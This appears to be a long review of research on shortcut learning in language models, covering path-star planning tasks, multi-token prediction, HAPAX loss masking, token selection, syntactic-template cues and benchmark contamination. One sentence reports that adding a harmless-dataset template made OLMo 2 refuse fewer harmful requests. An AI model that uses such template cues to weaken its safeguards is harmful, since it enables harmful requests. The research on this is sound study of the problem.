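With four heads, the model learned to follow an arm in the largest graph but still picked the arm at random. Huang and colleagues did find the backward method in a larger transformer trained on five arms of five nodes, so the result may depend on the amount of data or other training details.

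Zuhri and colleagues also tried DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction, which gives each later head the correct tokens in between. It solved both graphs of length 3 but did no better than chance on both graphs of length 5, possibly because those heads can use the lookup again.

### Whether the lookup is to blame

Bachmann and Nagarajan concluded that teacher forcing itself can prevent a model from learning tasks that require looking ahead. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes this. Frydenlund trained small decoder-only models, which read from left to right like today's chatbots, and generated new graphs throughout training so that they could not memorise them. The original task still defeated them, even with only nine nodes in the graph. But each of these changes made it learnable on small graphs:

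- Hide some of the earlier answer nodes, or replace them with random ones, and keep the ordinary loss.
- Train the model to rank the upcoming nodes by how soon they appear.
- Train on arms that have side branches, then test on plain ones.
- Name a random node on the arm as the target, instead of always the last.
- Mix graphs with arms of different lengths.

The last two changes leave the lookup fully available, so a model can learn the task even when the shortcut isn't blocked. Frydenlund argues that the model needs easier versions of the problem to learn from. In the example, choosing 7 takes two steps back from 9. If the input hides 7 and the model must predict 2, one step back is enough. If the target is 2, choosing 7 also takes only one step. A model can learn the single step first and then repeat it. In the original task, the revealed answer makes the later nodes too easy to provide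 this practice. Frydenlund calls this excess help "supervision adulteration".

Another experiment suggests that the hard part is following edges, not planning. The model first had to list the arms in numerical order, pairing each arm's first node with its last. It learned to name the correct node at one end of an arm but usually failed to find the node at the other end, which requires only following edges. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task.

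Frydenlund, Huang and colleagues, and Zuhri and colleagues all reproduced the failure, so the original experimental result stands. The broader claim is now much weaker. Bachmann and Nagarajan speculated that the same problem would stop a model from learning to plan a plot twist, but they did not test this. If mixing arm lengths is enough to make the puzzle learnable, then the failure depends on an unusually uniform training set, and changing the data can work if one adds different graphs instead of deleting existing ones.

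Some of the five changes are stronger evidence against the original diagnosis than others. Hiding earlier nodes is weaker evidence because it removes some of what teacher forcing reveals. Ranking future nodes is also weaker because, as Frydenlund acknowledges, it is no longer next-token prediction. The varied targets and lengths are better counterexamples, but when Frydenlund tried varied targets with the original data settings, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. None of the changes scaled to larger graphs, and nobody has explained why the model needs the easier versions.

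Frydenlund advises against using the path-star task to judge new planning methods. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still calls it "a minimal textbook adversarial example to next-token learning".

### Showing each call only its own subproblem

A model that writes out its reasoning can also pick up cues from its own earlier steps. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a design that hides most of those steps, both in training and in use. Whenever the model reaches a subproblem, it starts a new copy of itself that receives only that subproblem and returns only the answer.

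The task was to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), the steps are double(2) = 4, square(4) = 6 and add(6, 1) = 7. In the ordinary design, the model writes all the steps into one text, the full trace, and sees everything written so far. In the recursive design, the copy of the model that computes square(4) doesn't see the addition around it. Both designs used the same six-layer transformer and learned from the same computations, so only the visible text differed.

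On new expressions like those in training, the recursive model needed fewer examples to reach high accuracy, but the full-trace model caught up. The gap appeared when the test computations were longer than any in training, where the limit was 595 tokens:

| Length of the computation, relative to the limit | Full trace | Own subproblem only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
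| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Text length, as well as a shortcut, could explain this gap. The full-trace model has to read texts longer than any it has trained on, while most of the recursive model's subproblems stay short. The recursive model also got worse once some of its subproblems were longer than those in training.

To test for shortcuts, Yang and colleagues built six datasets with a planted cue. In one, a value that the model computed deep inside the expression always equalled the final answer during training. The full-trace model scored 100% while the cue matched the answer. When the cue stopped matching, the model's accuracy fell to 7.0%, and it copied the misleading value 92.7% of the time. The recursive model scored 87.3%. Across all six datasets, the full-trace model scored between 0.3% and 14.7% without the cue,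 and the recursive model scored between 86.0% and 99.7%.

Yang and colleagues prove that a full-trace transformer can represent the recursive method with only a modest increase in size, so its failure does not come from a lack of capacity. Like Marty and colleagues, they explain the choice of rule by description length, since copying a value can be a shorter rule than evaluating the expression. They also prove that a full-trace model that uses such a rule must get at least one training subproblem wrong when it sees that subproblem alone.

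The remedy works only if the copy can solve each subproblem from the text it can see, without anything hidden from earlier in the conversation. Someone also has to decide where each subproblem begins and ends, which is easy for nested arithmetic but much harder for an essay.

The theoretical guarantee covers only subproblems that appeared in training, though at test time they may appear inside a different larger problem. The model would still see a cue within the subproblem. All six planted cues were outside it, so the experiments show only that the design works against cues it was built to hide. The design can also lower accuracy when the cue still predicts the answer. On one dataset, the recursive model scored 90.3% under training conditions, compared with 99.7% for the full-trace model.

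Current AI systems often give subtasks separate contexts, which also saves computation. These experiments used only synthetic expressions, so whether separate contexts remove shortcuts in ordinary language tasks is untested.

### From puzzles to natural text

Bachmann and Nagarajan said it was unclear whether the failure they described occurs in ordinary text generation. Frydenlund's results give a reason to doubt that it does. Ordinary text contains problems of many lengths and levels of difficulty, so a model will often encounter an easier version of a problem it can't yet solve. Ordinary text also has more clues than a path-star graph, where the node numbers have no meaning. A reader of a detective story, for example, has many clues to the ending besides the previous sentence.

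Researchers have tested multi-token prediction on natural text more than any other remedy. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. Its adoption doesn't show that it removes shortcuts, because the extra prediction heads can also speed up generation by drafting several tokens for the main model to check at once.

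Teoh trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 31.5 billion tokens of educational web text. The multi-token models predicted three additional tokens. Lower perplexity is better, while the other rows are percentages for which higher is better. The maths and code scores are from models trained further on those subjects.

| Test | Next token only | Standard multi-token | Teoh's version |
|---|---|---|---|
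| Perplexity on web text | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average of eight language tests | 56.75 | 56.80 | 57.31 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 47.7 | 48.6 | 49.7 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 24.8 | 23.2 | 25.0 |
| Code (HumanEval, 64 attempts) | 39.0 | 40.9 | 43.9 |

The standard method hardly changed the average score on language tests, made perplexity worse and gave mixed results in maths. The gain in code was about three of HumanEval's 164 problems. Training was about 21% slower.

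Teoh found that the extra heads send mostly noise back to the rest of the network. Teoh's version removes this noise by training each head to match the prediction the model makes for the same token after seeing the tokens in between. Its improvement over the standard method therefore comes from a cleaner training signal rather than from hiding more of the answer.

These experiments use DeepSeek's design, which failed on path-star graphs of length 5, so they are a weak test of whether natural text contains shortcuts of this kind. Zuhri and colleagues also tested the simpler design, in which the extra heads don't receive the tokens in between. At 7 billion parameters, it did worse than ordinary training on seven of nine language tests and on both maths tests. However, they had removed three layers from the shared part of the network to make room for the extra heads, which probably accounts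 for some of the difference.

Token order prediction did not need such a cut, and it beat ordinary training on seven of the nine language tests. It was also the only method compared that solved every path-star graph. The same ability may not explain both results, because the method's results in maths and code, where planning should matter most, were mixed at this size. On competition maths, it scored 20.4%, compared with 21.7% for ordinary training.

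The closest method to answer hiding for natural text is Dual-MTP. In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned existing language models with extra heads and two losses. Both losses were for predicting the same tokens, one with all the earlier tokens visible and the other with a random part of them hidden. They wanted to make the model less dependent on any particular earlier token, because its own output may contain mistakes.

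Dual-MTP had the highest average score on four of five models, beating standard multi-token prediction by up to 2.46 points. The gains for the two smallest models were 0.55 and 0.18 points, while scores on some individual tests varied by several points between runs. Jiang and colleagues also found that the loss with the full text mattered for accuracy. This fits the path-star results, where hiding the whole answer often left a model unable to learn anything.

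## Leaving copyable words out of the pretraining loss

Ordinary text contains a cue like the lookup in path-star graphs. Once a document has mentioned Marie Curie, a model that reaches "Marie" again can predict "Curie" by copying, whatever the sentence is about. Documents repeat names, phrases and lines of code so often that copying greatly lowers the training loss. Keeping the repeated words in the text but excluding them from the loss can remove this incentive.

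### Hiding whole phrases from BERT

Researchers first tackled a related problem in models like BERT, which learn to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. BERT's training hides 15% of tokens at random. *PMI-Masking* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2020) showed that many of these blanks are too easy to fill. For example, a tokenizer may split "eigenvalue" into "e-igen-val-ue". If training hides only "igen", the model can predict it from the other pieces without using the rest of the sentence.

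One experiment compared hiding single word pieces with hiding whole words during training. It cut BERT's vocabulary from 30,000 tokens to 2,000, which split the average word into about two pieces. On SQuAD 2.0, a question set that includes unanswerable questions, BERT's F1 score fell from 79.3 to 72.8 when training hid single pieces, but only from 79.7 to 77.6 when it hid whole words.

Common phrases create the same problem, since "Kuala" gives away "Lumpur". To find them, Levine and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

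PMI(*w*₁*w*₂) = log [ *p*(*w*₁*w*₂) / (*p*(*w*₁) *p*(*w*₂)) ]

If two words each make up one in 10,000 words of a corpus, chance would put them side by side once in 100 million. If the pair occurs once in 100,000, it is 1,000 times as common as chance would predict, and its PMI, the natural log of that ratio, is 6.9. A longer phrase gets the lowest score from all the ways of splitting it, so "Kuala Lumpur is" scores low because of the split before "is". The researchers collected 800,000 phrases of two to five words, which covered about half of the corpus, and hid all the words of each chosen phrase together.

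After a million training steps, BERT scored 81.4 on SQuAD 2.0 with this method of hiding phrases, 80.3 with random stretches of words hidden, and 79.6 with words hidden at random. Hiding random stretches caught up when training ran longer on the same text, but hiding phrases stayed ahead when there was over three times as much text.

The model trained on hidden phrases was much worse at filling in a single token, with a perplexity of 21.85 against 2.96 for the model trained with random hiding. It had rarely been trained to predict one word of a phrase from the others. It still did better on reading tasks, so a worse loss doesn't show that a remedy of this kind has failed.

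### How induction heads copy

Models that read from left to right can also use an earlier occurrence of the same phrase. They do this with induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. Copying takes two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the token before it. The first "Curie" then carries a record that "Marie" preceded it.
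2. When the model reaches the second "Marie", the induction head looks for a token with the mark "Marie". It finds "Curie" and raises the probability that "Curie" comes next.

Induction heads can do this with any pair of tokens, even random ones. They form early in training, during a short period when the loss drops sharply and models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads, including some that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern or task from the prompt. They had strong causal evidence for small models but mainly correlations for large ones.

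If they are right, copying is a step towards a harder skill, so removing the incentive to copy should damage in-context learning as a whole.

### The HAPAX rule

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, tested this with a training method called HAPAX, after the Greek term for a word that occurs only once in a text. HAPAX keeps every token in the input but leaves a token out of the loss if it and the token before it form a pair that has already appeared in the model's context window.

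In the sentence "Marie Curie wrote to Pierre before Marie Curie left", with each word treated as one token, HAPAX leaves only the second "Curie" out of the loss, because "Marie Curie" has occurred before. It keeps the second "Marie" because "before Marie" is new. It also keeps "left", where an induction head would wrongly predict "wrote", the word that followed the first "Curie".

If *U* is the set of positions that remain, the loss is

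*L* = −(1/|*U*|) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), summed over *t* in *U*

Here, that is the ordinary average over eight of the nine words.

Şahin and colleagues trained two models from scratch, with a billion parameters each, on the Pile, a public collection of text. Both processed 40 billion tokens, but HAPAX excluded 31.7% of them from the loss. Some of the excluded tokens were not really examples of copying, because a pair such as "of the" recurs in almost any long passage and a model can often predict it from grammar.

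They also tried to suppress the induction heads directly, but this failed. When they penalised the heads' attention pattern, the model learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position and kept copying. When they repeatedly reset the heads to random values in a smaller model, that model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. Copying still lowered the loss in both cases, so training produced another way to do it.

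### What the model lost and kept

HAPAX cut the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences by 66%. Only one of the model's 128 attention heads ever scored above 80% on a test for the induction pattern, compared with 12 after ordinary training, and that one head developed gradually. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) got a similar effect in a much smaller model. They almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming by down-weighting the tokens that fit the induction pattern, and up-weighting those tokens made the heads form sooner.

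The model also lost useful abilities. Its accuracy at choosing the first of three listed words fell from 94.9% to 19.1%, and its accuracy at finding a person's name in a text fell from 72.0% to 19.9%. Of 28 tasks whose answer is in the prompt, it did significantly worse on 23 and better on one.

Şahin and colleagues were more interested in 34 tasks where the model has to generate the answer. Each prompt gives five solved examples and a new question. A shortened version is "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", where the answer is "Cairo". When a task has few possible answers, the correct one often appears in the examples by chance, so they also ran every task with examples that exclude the correct answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

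| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and capital letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

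HAPAX's entire shortfall in the standard setting comes from the sentence-level tasks, such as judging sentiment and sorting news by topic. On the other 31 tasks, the average was 20.4% with HAPAX and 18.8% with ordinary training.

HAPAX made the model much worse at predicting text in general. After 5,000 of the 20,000 training steps, its loss on new text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for ordinary training. At a loss of 2.67, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 7%; at 3.76, about 2%. When Şahin and colleagues instead left out 31.7% of positions at random, the loss was 2.70, so nearly all of the damage comes from which tokens HAPAX leaves out rather than how many. They stopped this control at 5,000 steps, so it doesn't show how random masking would affect the 34 tasks by the end of training.

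### A new cue in place of the old one

HAPAX appears to have created a new shortcut. It excludes from the loss every token that completes a pair seen earlier in the text. For the tokens that remain, the correct prediction is never a token that has already followed the current one, so a model can lower its loss by learning not to predict those tokens.

There are signs that this happened. As training went on, the HAPAX model got worse at repeating passages of natural text. Of the ten heads that best fit the induction pattern, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two after ordinary training.

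The sentiment task supports the same conclusion. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 17.4% in the standard setting, far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. The model may often have answered with neither label, but that alone would not explain why its accuracy rose to 36.8% when the examples excluded the correct answer. With only two labels, this exclusion means all five examples have the wrong label, which helps a model that avoids repeats and causes one that copies labels from the prompt to fail almost every time. The ordinarily trained model's accuracy fell from 64.6% in the standard setting to 2.7% with the answer excluded.

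So neither setting is neutral, and comparing 22.1% with 15.1% probably makes HAPAX look better than it is. The tasks on word forms and translation are better evidence, because their answers rarely appear in the examples and the two settings give nearly the same scores. HAPAX improved scores on both groups of tasks. Part of the gain may come from the model no longer repeating an earlier answer by mistake, but it still has to know a verb's past tense to produce it.

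Şahin and colleagues also found that the HAPAX model had a lower loss than the ordinary model on tokens that copying can't predict. This comparison favours HAPAX too, since those are the only tokens it trained on. In real use, a model gets no advance information about whether the next word will be a repeat.

The results still count against the idea that a model must become good at copying before it can learn a task from examples. They don't show that it could do so without induction heads, because the HAPAX model kept about a third of the ordinary model's copying accuracy. HAPAX also damaged in-context learning by Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares the loss early and late in a text, since the model's loss was higher at the 500th token than at the 50th.

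Copying also differs from the shortcuts in NLI because it is often the right thing to do. A programmer has to repeat a variable name exactly, and a reading-comprehension answer is usually a phrase from the passage. Şahin and colleagues designed HAPAX to study how in-context learning develops and don't propose it as a way to train better models. It did have one practical benefit when the models wrote freely. The ordinary model tended to fall into loops, and GPT-4o-mini more often rated the HAPAX model's text as somewhat fluent.

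### Stricter masking, a larger model and more seeds

Exact matching misses near-copies, such as "National" with and without a leading space. A stricter variant treats two tokens as the same if their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.3 (identical directions score 1). This left 52.5% of tokens out of the loss and cut accuracy at repeating random sequences by 89%. Average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9% in the standard setting and 12.8% with the answer excluded.

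Translation was the exception, at 7.9%, compared with 6.1% for the original rule. Şahin and colleagues suggest that the looser matching removes many related words within one language but few pairs of words from different languages, so translation gets a larger share of the training signal. The lower scores on other tasks could come from stricter suppression of copying or from having less than half of the tokens to learn from. Training with a random mask of the same size would help separate these two explanations.

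The original rule did better in models with 2.8 billion parameters. HAPAX scored 25.2% on the 34 tasks, compared with 23.0% for ordinary training. With the answer excluded, HAPAX scored 30.3% and ordinary training 18.4%. The sentiment scores were 28.8% in the standard setting and 86.7% with the answer excluded, which again suggests that the model avoids repeats.

The main results come from one random seed. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs of billion-parameter models, on different hardware and at a different numerical precision. These runs showed the same changes in the induction heads, and the ability to generate answers emerged at about the same time with and without HAPAX. The overall pattern is therefore fairly secure, but a one-point difference on the 34 tasks is not.

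### What loss masking leaves in place

A token that HAPAX leaves out of the loss still affects training, because the model uses it to predict later tokens. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by replacing about 10% of the tokens in a training corpus with plausible but wrong words that a small language model had chosen. Leaving exactly those words out of the loss recovered none of the damage. Marking the unreliable words in the input recovered about 40%, even though the model still trained to predict them.

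Copied words are correct, so leaving them in the context does not mislead the model. HAPAX only needs to remove the reward for predicting them, which it does by masking their loss. Masking would not fix a cue that misleads the model about the words that follow, because the model would still see the cue.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used both options to keep medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of a model. They used a classifier to find medical tokens, then either left those tokens out of the loss or also replaced them in the input with a placeholder. With replacement, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) did so badly on medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Deleting whole documents had a much smaller effect, and an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the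 compute to match the result. Both methods became more effective as models grew.

### Choosing tokens for their usefulness

HAPAX selects tokens by a fixed rule, whether or not they are worth learning. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, select them by how much the model still has to gain. They first train a reference model on a small, high-quality dataset. For each token in the main corpus, they then compute the excess loss:

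excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

The model trains only on the tokens with the highest excess loss, usually the top 60% or 70% of each batch. If a proof step has a loss of 3.0 in the model and 0.5 in the reference, its excess loss is 2.5, and the model trains on it. A random serial number might have a loss of 9 in both, so the model skips it. A copyable "Curie" might have a loss of 0.1 in both and would also be skipped, but only after the model had learned to copy. Unlike HAPAX, the method therefore does not stop a model from learning the shortcut.

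Lin and colleagues continued training existing models on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Across nine maths tests, a model with 1.1 billion parameters averaged 38.1% with selection and 21.6% without. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 66.2% with selection and 55.8% without. Some of these large gains may come from information passed on by the reference model, which had trained on 500 million tokens of curated maths that the comparison models didn't have.

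Selecting tokens needs a random control as much as filtering examples does. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) includes one for instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.7% on competition maths after training on all tokens, 14.7% with Rho-1's selection and 11.3% with a random selection. On four general tests, however, both selections averaged about 45%, compared with 40.8% for all tokens. Most of that benefit seems to come from training on fewer tokens, regardless of which ones.

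Later methods mainly change how the selection works. *BLADE* (2026) keeps the same 60% share of tokens and scored 1.15 points higher than Rho-1 on general tests after processing 5 billion tokens. *ReMiT* (2026) reweights tokens instead of discarding any, and uses a model already improved by reinforcement learning as its reference, so it doesn't need to train a special one. Neither result shows whether selecting or reweighting tokens makes a model rely less on shortcuts, because a token can be useful for a benchmark and still be predictable from a cue.

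### Teaching reasoning from the start

In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem lies in next-token prediction itself. A model that reads many sums such as "5+3=8" can learn that an equals sign follows the second number without learning to add. They worry that ordinary pretraining ingrains such habits so deeply that later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can't undo them.

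They propose using reinforcement learning from the start, rewarding a model for working through steps. Random exploration is hopeless with a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens, so the model would begin with synthetic tasks that use few symbols. It would also read only a short stretch of text at a time and fetch facts from a separate memory, which leaves fewer chance patterns to exploit. The short window would also hide many copyable phrases, but the model would then need the memory to repeat something exactly.

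Han and colleagues ran their main experiment on the board game Go, using a small 9×9 board. A program that learned by reinforcement alone outperformed one that first imitated expert players. This supports the worry about early habits, but Go has a clear winner and few possible moves, and they did not pretrain a language model in this way.

They also gave six language models from 2024 simple tasks in two obscure programming languages, with the rules in the prompt. In one language, OpenAI's o1 printed two-letter words correctly 71% of the time after a single example, while no other model exceeded 3%. On sorting five numbers, o1 scored only 1%. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason with reinforcement learning, but only after ordinary pretraining, so its lead in printing words is good evidence for reinforcement learning but weak evidence that it has to come before pretraining.

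During pretraining, *LoopRPT* (2026) applies reinforcement-style losses only to the tokens about which a teacher model is most uncertain. A teacher that can copy would be confident about most repeated words, so the losses would rarely apply to them.

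## Finding shortcuts in the data of large language models

Most of the filters described so far need a label for every example, because they look for features that predict the label. A large language model trains on trillions of tokens about many subjects, and most of that text has no label except the next token. To filter this text for shortcuts, developers need a definition of the unwanted cue, a detector that recognises the cue in different wording, and a way to measure its effect without retraining a large model.

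### Sentence patterns linked to subjects

One possible cue is the syntactic template, a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often in training data. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both have the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that a model answered the nonsensical question with "France". They suspected that models link templates to subjects such as geography and sometimes answer from the link alone.

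To create such a link deliberately, they took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a city is in, and gave each kind of fact its own template. One template produced the sentence "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on 21,606 examples. The table shows how often the models gave the right final word or name, in per cent. "Own" means the template used for that kind of fact in training, and "other" means the template used for a different kind of fact.

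| Change to the wording | 1B, own | 1B, other | 7B, own | 7B, other | 13B, own | 13B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 42 | 92 | 51 | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 | 40 | 91 | 43 | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 | 41 | 90 | 49 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | 53 | 44 | 75 | 63 | 84 | 50 |

Switching templates lowered the models' scores by 41 to 54 points, with the largest drop in the largest model. Antonyms lowered scores no more than synonyms did, so the models' answers depended little on how the sentence related the two names.

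The experiment shows that models can learn the link, but the template was the main clue they had to what the question was. Shaib and colleagues kept the wording neutral so that a sentence about a person wouldn't reveal whether it called for a birthplace, an occupation or a religion. Switching the template therefore removed information that even a careful reader would need. It would be more worrying if models relied on the template when the words already made the question clear.

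The models also used more than the order of the parts of speech, since random words reduced their accuracy to 13–24%. Zewe, who covered the research for MIT News, writes that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense, but in this experiment they did so less than a quarter of the time.

### Testing released models for the link

Shaib and colleagues next tested released models on prompts from FlanV2, a collection that puts existing datasets into a fixed set of templates. They gave a model each example in every template. If the model answered correctly, they counted that template as in-domain for the example, and otherwise as cross-domain. They then changed the wording and compared the two groups. When the task was to judge the sentiment of tweets and the change was to use synonyms, accuracy was as follows:

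| Model | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% |

These gaps are hard to interpret. After a small change in a prompt's wording, a model will probably still be right if it was right before, and still be wrong if it was wrong. The procedure would therefore find a gap in any model that is sensitive to wording, whether or not it links templates to subjects. The samples also seem tiny, since GPT-4o's four in-domain scores on the tweets are all multiples of one sixteenth and Llama 4's are all multiples of one sixth. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that only OLMo 2 is known to have trained on these datasets and that they tested no reasoning models.

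They also found that adding a template from a harmless dataset made OLMo 2 refuse fewer harmful requests.

They did not try a remedy, but according to Zewe, they may next add a wider variety of templates to training data. This would probably work on their synthetic data, where each kind of fact had only one template. In a real corpus, someone would first have to identify which templates go with which subjects. Software can tag parts of speech, so a search like UNMASK could look for such patterns, but it would need subject labels to test them against.

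### Which of two cues a model follows

A corpus contains too many linked features to check every pair, so it would help to know which ones models tend to follow. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to distinguish two classes of text that always differed in two ways. In one case, the first class was code with Spanish text and the second was English prose. When the model saw Spanish prose or English code, it classified the text by language rather than by whether it was code.

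They repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and found that they could score each feature's strength with a single number. The difference between two features' scores correctly predicted which one the model would follow in 92% of the pairs left out of the calculation. The ranking was similar in four larger models. This fits Lovering and colleagues' finding that models need more counterexamples when the cue is easier to detect than the rule.

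The strongest features included the language of a text and the replacement of letters with digits throughout it, while the weakest included lying, harmful advice and flattery. A developer who trains a model to detect lies should therefore worry about almost any other difference between the honest and dishonest examples. Stating the intended feature in the prompt usually helped, but at this size it often failed for features like lying.

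The most relevant result for filtering is about counterexamples, texts in which the two features disagree and the label follows the weaker one. The number of counterexamples mattered, but their share of the training set did not. Deleting shortcut examples raises only that share, so this result favours adding counterexamples over filtering. However, the result comes from synthetic passages with two classes. The researchers are fairly confident in the overall picture, but think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong.

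The training method can matter too. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compares methods at two levels of spurious correlation, 10% and 90%. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90%. Methods that learn from preferences between answers were relatively robust in maths, while fine-tuning on example answers did better on complex tasks with a lot of context.

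### Benchmark problems in other words

Training data can also contain the problems that researchers later use to test the model. A model that was trained on a test problem may solve it without the general skill that the test is meant to measure. Developers usually search for such problems by looking for n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive tokens) that appear in both the training data and the test.

These searches find very little. *FLUX* (2026) reports that one flagged 243 of about 62 million documents, and calls this negligible. But a low count is weak evidence that a corpus is clean. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search for shared runs of eight tokens, which will miss any paraphrased or translated test problem. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a trillion-token corpus translated across 36 languages, raises the same concern because a translated test problem can still inflate scores.

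Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for what n-grams miss. They call a training text a semantic duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve the one is enough to solve the other, however different the wording. They used Olmo 3 because its training data is public, and searched all of its fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. Their search had four steps:

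1. Use a language model to turn every training text and test problem into an embedding.
2. For each test problem, rank the texts in each of five training datasets by how similar their embeddings are to the problem's.
3. Take 100 of the closest matches from each dataset and have Gemini 3 Flash judge whether they pose the same task or a broader one that includes it.
4. Have a stronger Gemini model check the pairs that the first one flagged.

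They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems, which come from programming contests. They found none for MuSR, a set of long stories such as murder mysteries. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed that error.

Standard filters would have removed few of the semantic duplicates. The best single method caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together caught 10.9% and 0.6%.

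Spiesberger and colleagues call their counts lower bounds because they checked only the closest matches and the judge missed some duplicates. But the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs in a hand-labelled sample, and a single flagged pair marks a test problem as contaminated. If each problem has 100 pairs, a false-positive rate of 1.4% would by itself mark 76% of the problems. The second check should have removed many of these errors, but the paper does not report how many remained.

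The MBPP figure is more reliable, because about 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates, far more than the judge's errors could explain. For CodeForces, the best evidence is that 28.4% of problems had a duplicate as their closest match.

Deciding which duplicates are shortcuts is harder than counting them. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate in the training data is another function that does the same. Programmers write such functions all the time. A model that has learned to flatten lists from ordinary code has learned part of the skill that MBPP is meant to test, so it is not obvious that anyone should delete the example.

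### What practising on duplicates does to scores

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of half of each benchmark. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the worked solutions. The researchers then tested Olmo 3 on both halves and on a related benchmark: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

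| Training data | Before | Practised half | Other half | Related benchmark, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, most altered duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
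| MBPP, new solutions in Python | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

Olmo 3 improved by more than 20 points on both halves of MuSR but didn't improve on TrueDetective, a related benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. TrueDetective is a weak check, however, because Olmo 3 scores barely above chance on it. ARC-Challenge isn't much better as a check on logic puzzles, since its questions are about science.

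The training stories duplicated none of the problems in the other half of MuSR, but they were of the same kind and helped just as much there as on the practised half. The model seems to have learned how to handle this type of puzzle. A filter that deleted only duplicates of individual test problems would therefore leave much of the advantage in place if other puzzles of the same kind remained.

Fine-tuning on the corpus texts with the most similar embeddings, excluding duplicates, hardly changed the MuSR score. The paper treats this as evidence that topical similarity does not explain the gains. The MuSR result is limited evidence for this, because the closest texts in the corpus did not resemble MuSR problems. The comparison is more convincing for MBPP, where similar texts that were not duplicates raised accuracy by only 2.4 points.

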